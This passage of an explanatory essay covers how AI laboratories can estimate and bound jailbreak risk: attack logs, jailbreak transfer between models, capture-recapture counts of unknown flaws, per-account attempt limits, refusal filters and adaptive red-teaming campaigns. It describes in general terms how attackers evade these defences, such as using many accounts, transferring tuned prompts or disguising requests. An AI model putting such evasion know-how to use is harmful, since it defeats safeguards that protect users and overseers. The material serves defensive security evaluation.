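The laboratory's fixes also change the attacks. Blocking one method encourages attackers to try others, and *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021) notes that software patches can reveal vulnerabilities to attackers who didn't know about them.

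A log of attacks on one model is a reasonable guide to the same model after another round of the same safety training, but a poorer guide to a successor trained from scratch. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models and measured how often each failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. When two models differed only in the order of their post-training examples, these rates had a correlation of 0.984. When the models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.811. The most successful of 91 types of attack was the same for both models in 67% of pairs with a shared pretraining run, but in 27% of pairs without one.

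The most serious gap in an attack log may be deliberate, because someone with a reliable attack has good reason to use it rarely or save it for later. Attacks that the laboratory doesn't detect never enter the log either. Outside researchers have even less data, since Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic.

### Counting vulnerabilities nobody has reported

Security researchers have tried to estimate what is missing from such records with capture–recapture, a method for counting wild animals. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, explains it with frogs. Someone catches and marks n₁ frogs, releases them, and later catches n₂ frogs, of which m have marks. The marked share of the second catch should match the marked share of the pond, so the estimated number of frogs is

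n₁n₂/m.

If the first catch is 41 frogs and the second is 62, six of them marked, the estimate is 424 frogs, or 377 with a standard correction for small numbers. To estimate the number of vulnerabilities in a program, two teams search it independently, and m is the number of vulnerabilities that both find.

Geer wanted to know whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or dense, because fixing one clearly improves a program that has six but makes no detectable difference to one that has 6,000. Software engineers had already used capture–recapture to count design faults, but in 2015 Geer knew of nobody who had applied it to vulnerabilities still unknown to a program's developers.

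Capture-recapture assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, but some are trivial to find and others nearly impossible. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws and 10,000 hard ones, and two teams search it independently. Each team finds any given easy flaw with probability 0.9 and any given hard one with probability 0.001. On average, each team finds 100 flaws, about 81 of which the other team also finds. The estimated total is then 100 × 100/81, or about 123, when the true number is 10,100.

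Geer suggests grouping flaws that are about equally easy to find and counting each group separately, as an earlier study of design reviews recommended. This works only if several searchers find some of the same flaws in each group. In the example, the two teams would find about 20 hard flaws between them but almost never the same one. Searchers also differ in skill, and Geer remarks that "the most skilled ones are not talking".

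*Taking Stock* (2017) compiled more than 2,600 vulnerabilities to estimate how often independent parties find the same one. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used reports to the Chromium and Firefox bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for vulnerabilities, to estimate how hard the vulnerabilities are to discover. Such work helps a company judge whether an attacker is likely to find a reported flaw before its own experts do, but it is much less informative about flaws that nobody reports.

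A count of known flaws can also become outdated when a new kind of searcher appears. Aggarwal and Singh's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* describes a two-week search of Firefox with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The search produced 112 reports, and Mozilla confirmed 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them highly severe, in a browser that people had been auditing for decades. Aggarwal and Singh work for HackerOne, which sells security testing, and their argument that vulnerabilities are dense uses a calculation with invented inputs. But the Firefox result shows that many years of human searching had left flaws that a different searcher could find quickly.

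In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) uses the theory of computing to argue that there is no reason to think the supply of vulnerabilities is limited in practice. He recommends working on fast patching and resilient systems.

Capture–recapture can work when the records are close to independent. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, estimated the total number of actions AI agents took by comparing several incomplete logs, while a separate program counted the true total. In a live test where log-collecting components crashed and restarted, the 95% interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs, excluding 23 other runs that were set aside.

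In a simulation, Theodoro then made two of the logs lose more of the actions that the third could not show. When the loss rate for those actions was a fifth higher, the interval contained the true total in only 18.7% of trials, yet it was barely wider than before. Nothing in the output revealed the problem. Attackers create this sort of dependence on purpose, because an attack designed to avoid one detector will often avoid the others.

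### Limiting the number of attempts

A laboratory without a usable sample of attacks can still restrict what attackers can do, for example by limiting each account to m tries. If each try has probability x of making the model fail, the chance of at least one failure is at most m · x. For an attacker who searches at random, with 100 tries and a failure probability of 27 in a million per try, this bound is 0.27%.

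The limit of 100 tries has to apply to each person, not just each account, because someone with 1,000 accounts gets 100,000 tries and a 93% chance of success. Someone who knows enough to be 1,000 times more likely to choose a request the model fails on has the same chance with only 100 tries. The limit doesn't affect someone who already has a working attack.

Attackers can also develop prompts on one model and use them on another. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of jailbreak prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a model from a different pretraining run on the same data. The prompts worked 93% as often as on the first model, and 92% as often when the training data differed too. The best single attack often differs between models, but a set of good attacks transfers well, at least among small models with the same safety training.

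For this reason, Littlewood and colleagues propose measuring security by the effort an attacker spends before the first breach, including money, skill and time spent studying other systems. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated one part of this effort, the hours participants spent, during a public bounty programme that drew 113 reports of jailbreaks. It counted the short periods in which each participant sent at least one query and checked the total against a survey.

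*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tries a series of attack strategies on a model and plots the probability that at least one has succeeded after each additional strategy. A laboratory could use this curve to choose a limit on attempts, but it applies only to the strategies tested, and an attacker with a better strategy would start with a higher chance of success. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) similarly estimates the cost of finding one working attack, because real attackers may need only one.

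### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

A filter in front of the model can restore a bound on the uncovered mass, whatever distribution an attacker's requests come from, by refusing any request of a kind absent from both the safety data and the log. In the invented example, the filter would also refuse about 0.9% of ordinary requests, most of them harmless.

The guarantee depends on the sorting program, which an attacker can also try to fool by making an unfamiliar request look familiar. It doesn't rule out failures on the kinds of request that training covered, and an attacker can search for the wording most likely to cause one.

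Goldwasser and colleagues proved a bound on a classifier's errors. Their method trains the classifier, which could for instance decide whether to refuse a request, and then collects a batch of new, unlabeled inputs. An adversary who knows the classifier and all its training data may choose the whole batch. The method searches for another rule that agrees with the classifier on nearly all the training data but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. It declines to classify the inputs on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no more such rules.

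This method catches attacks that a distance filter would miss. An adversary who repeats one error many times creates a dense cluster in the batch, and the method can use that density to reject the cluster even if it lies close to the training data. In an experiment with handwritten letters, the simplest version of the method stayed accurate while rejecting mostly the adversary's inputs.

With n training examples and n new inputs, the error rate on the new inputs plus the share of ordinary inputs rejected is at most about √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, d, measures how complicated the possible rules are. If d is 100 and n is a million, the bound is about 1%. For large neural networks, d can be in the billions, in which case a million examples give no guarantee.

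The proof also assumes that the correct rule is in the known class and stays the same, and it can't bound how many of the attacker's inputs the method rejects. Since the method needs a whole batch of inputs, a laboratory that answers requests immediately could use it only to review the day's traffic afterwards.

Protection against every possible distribution also takes a lot of computation. Diakonikolas and colleagues studied inputs with D numerical features and rules that combine just two linear cutoffs. For a broad family of algorithms, the computation needed to keep the error below ε grows at least as fast as D raised to a power proportional to 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples the exponent. For some related tasks in which rare inputs must stay rare, they found algorithms for which the exponent grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

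### Testing that imitates attackers

Adaptive testing comes closer to real attacks than a fixed list of prompts does. In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) used one model to write tests and another to judge the responses, and each result helped determine what the system tested next. For every tested model with an available baseline, this found more failures than replaying fixed prompts. Zhang and colleagues warn that the results don't estimate how often failures happen in deployment, because the system is designed to concentrate on weaknesses it has already found, as a greybox fuzzer does.

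A laboratory can still draw statistical conclusions if it counts each whole campaign as one trial. As Kaur explains, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last response, has run one trial. A second trial has to start over with a different tester. If 20 independent campaigns all fail to break a model, the 95% upper limit on the success rate of another such campaign is about 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 campaigns, all of which must fail.

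A campaign that fails to break a model can still be strong evidence that the model is safe. If a campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time, one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed set would need about 4,400 prompts without the model failing to provide the same evidence, if an unsafe model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptably safe one on one in 2,000.

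A high success rate against unsafe models isn't enough. If the campaign would also break an acceptably safe model 85% of the time, five failed campaigns in a row would be weaker evidence of safety than that single failure. The laboratory therefore has to measure how often its testers succeed against both models known to be unsafe and models it considers acceptably safe.

Counting campaigns removes the need for an assumption about requests, but the 14% limit then applies to real attackers only if they are no more skilled, patient or inventive than the testers.

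### Guarantees for every input

Worst-case methods don't use an input distribution. As Böhme explains, a program verifier that finishes without finding a counterexample has proved that a property holds for every input. The property therefore holds for any input an attacker chooses.

Such a proof needs a precise definition of failure. A verifier can check that a program never reads outside its own memory, but nobody has a comparably precise definition of a response that breaks a safety policy. Forbidden actions are easier to define than forbidden text. For example, a separate program can block every payment that lacks a manager's approval, regardless of what the user types or the model replies.

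The proof also covers only the system it describes. In July 2017, a thief stole $31 million on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw in a protocol's implementation, even though the protocol's cryptographic design had passed formal verification. A payment block could fail in the same way if it contained a bug or if someone tricked the manager into approving the payment.
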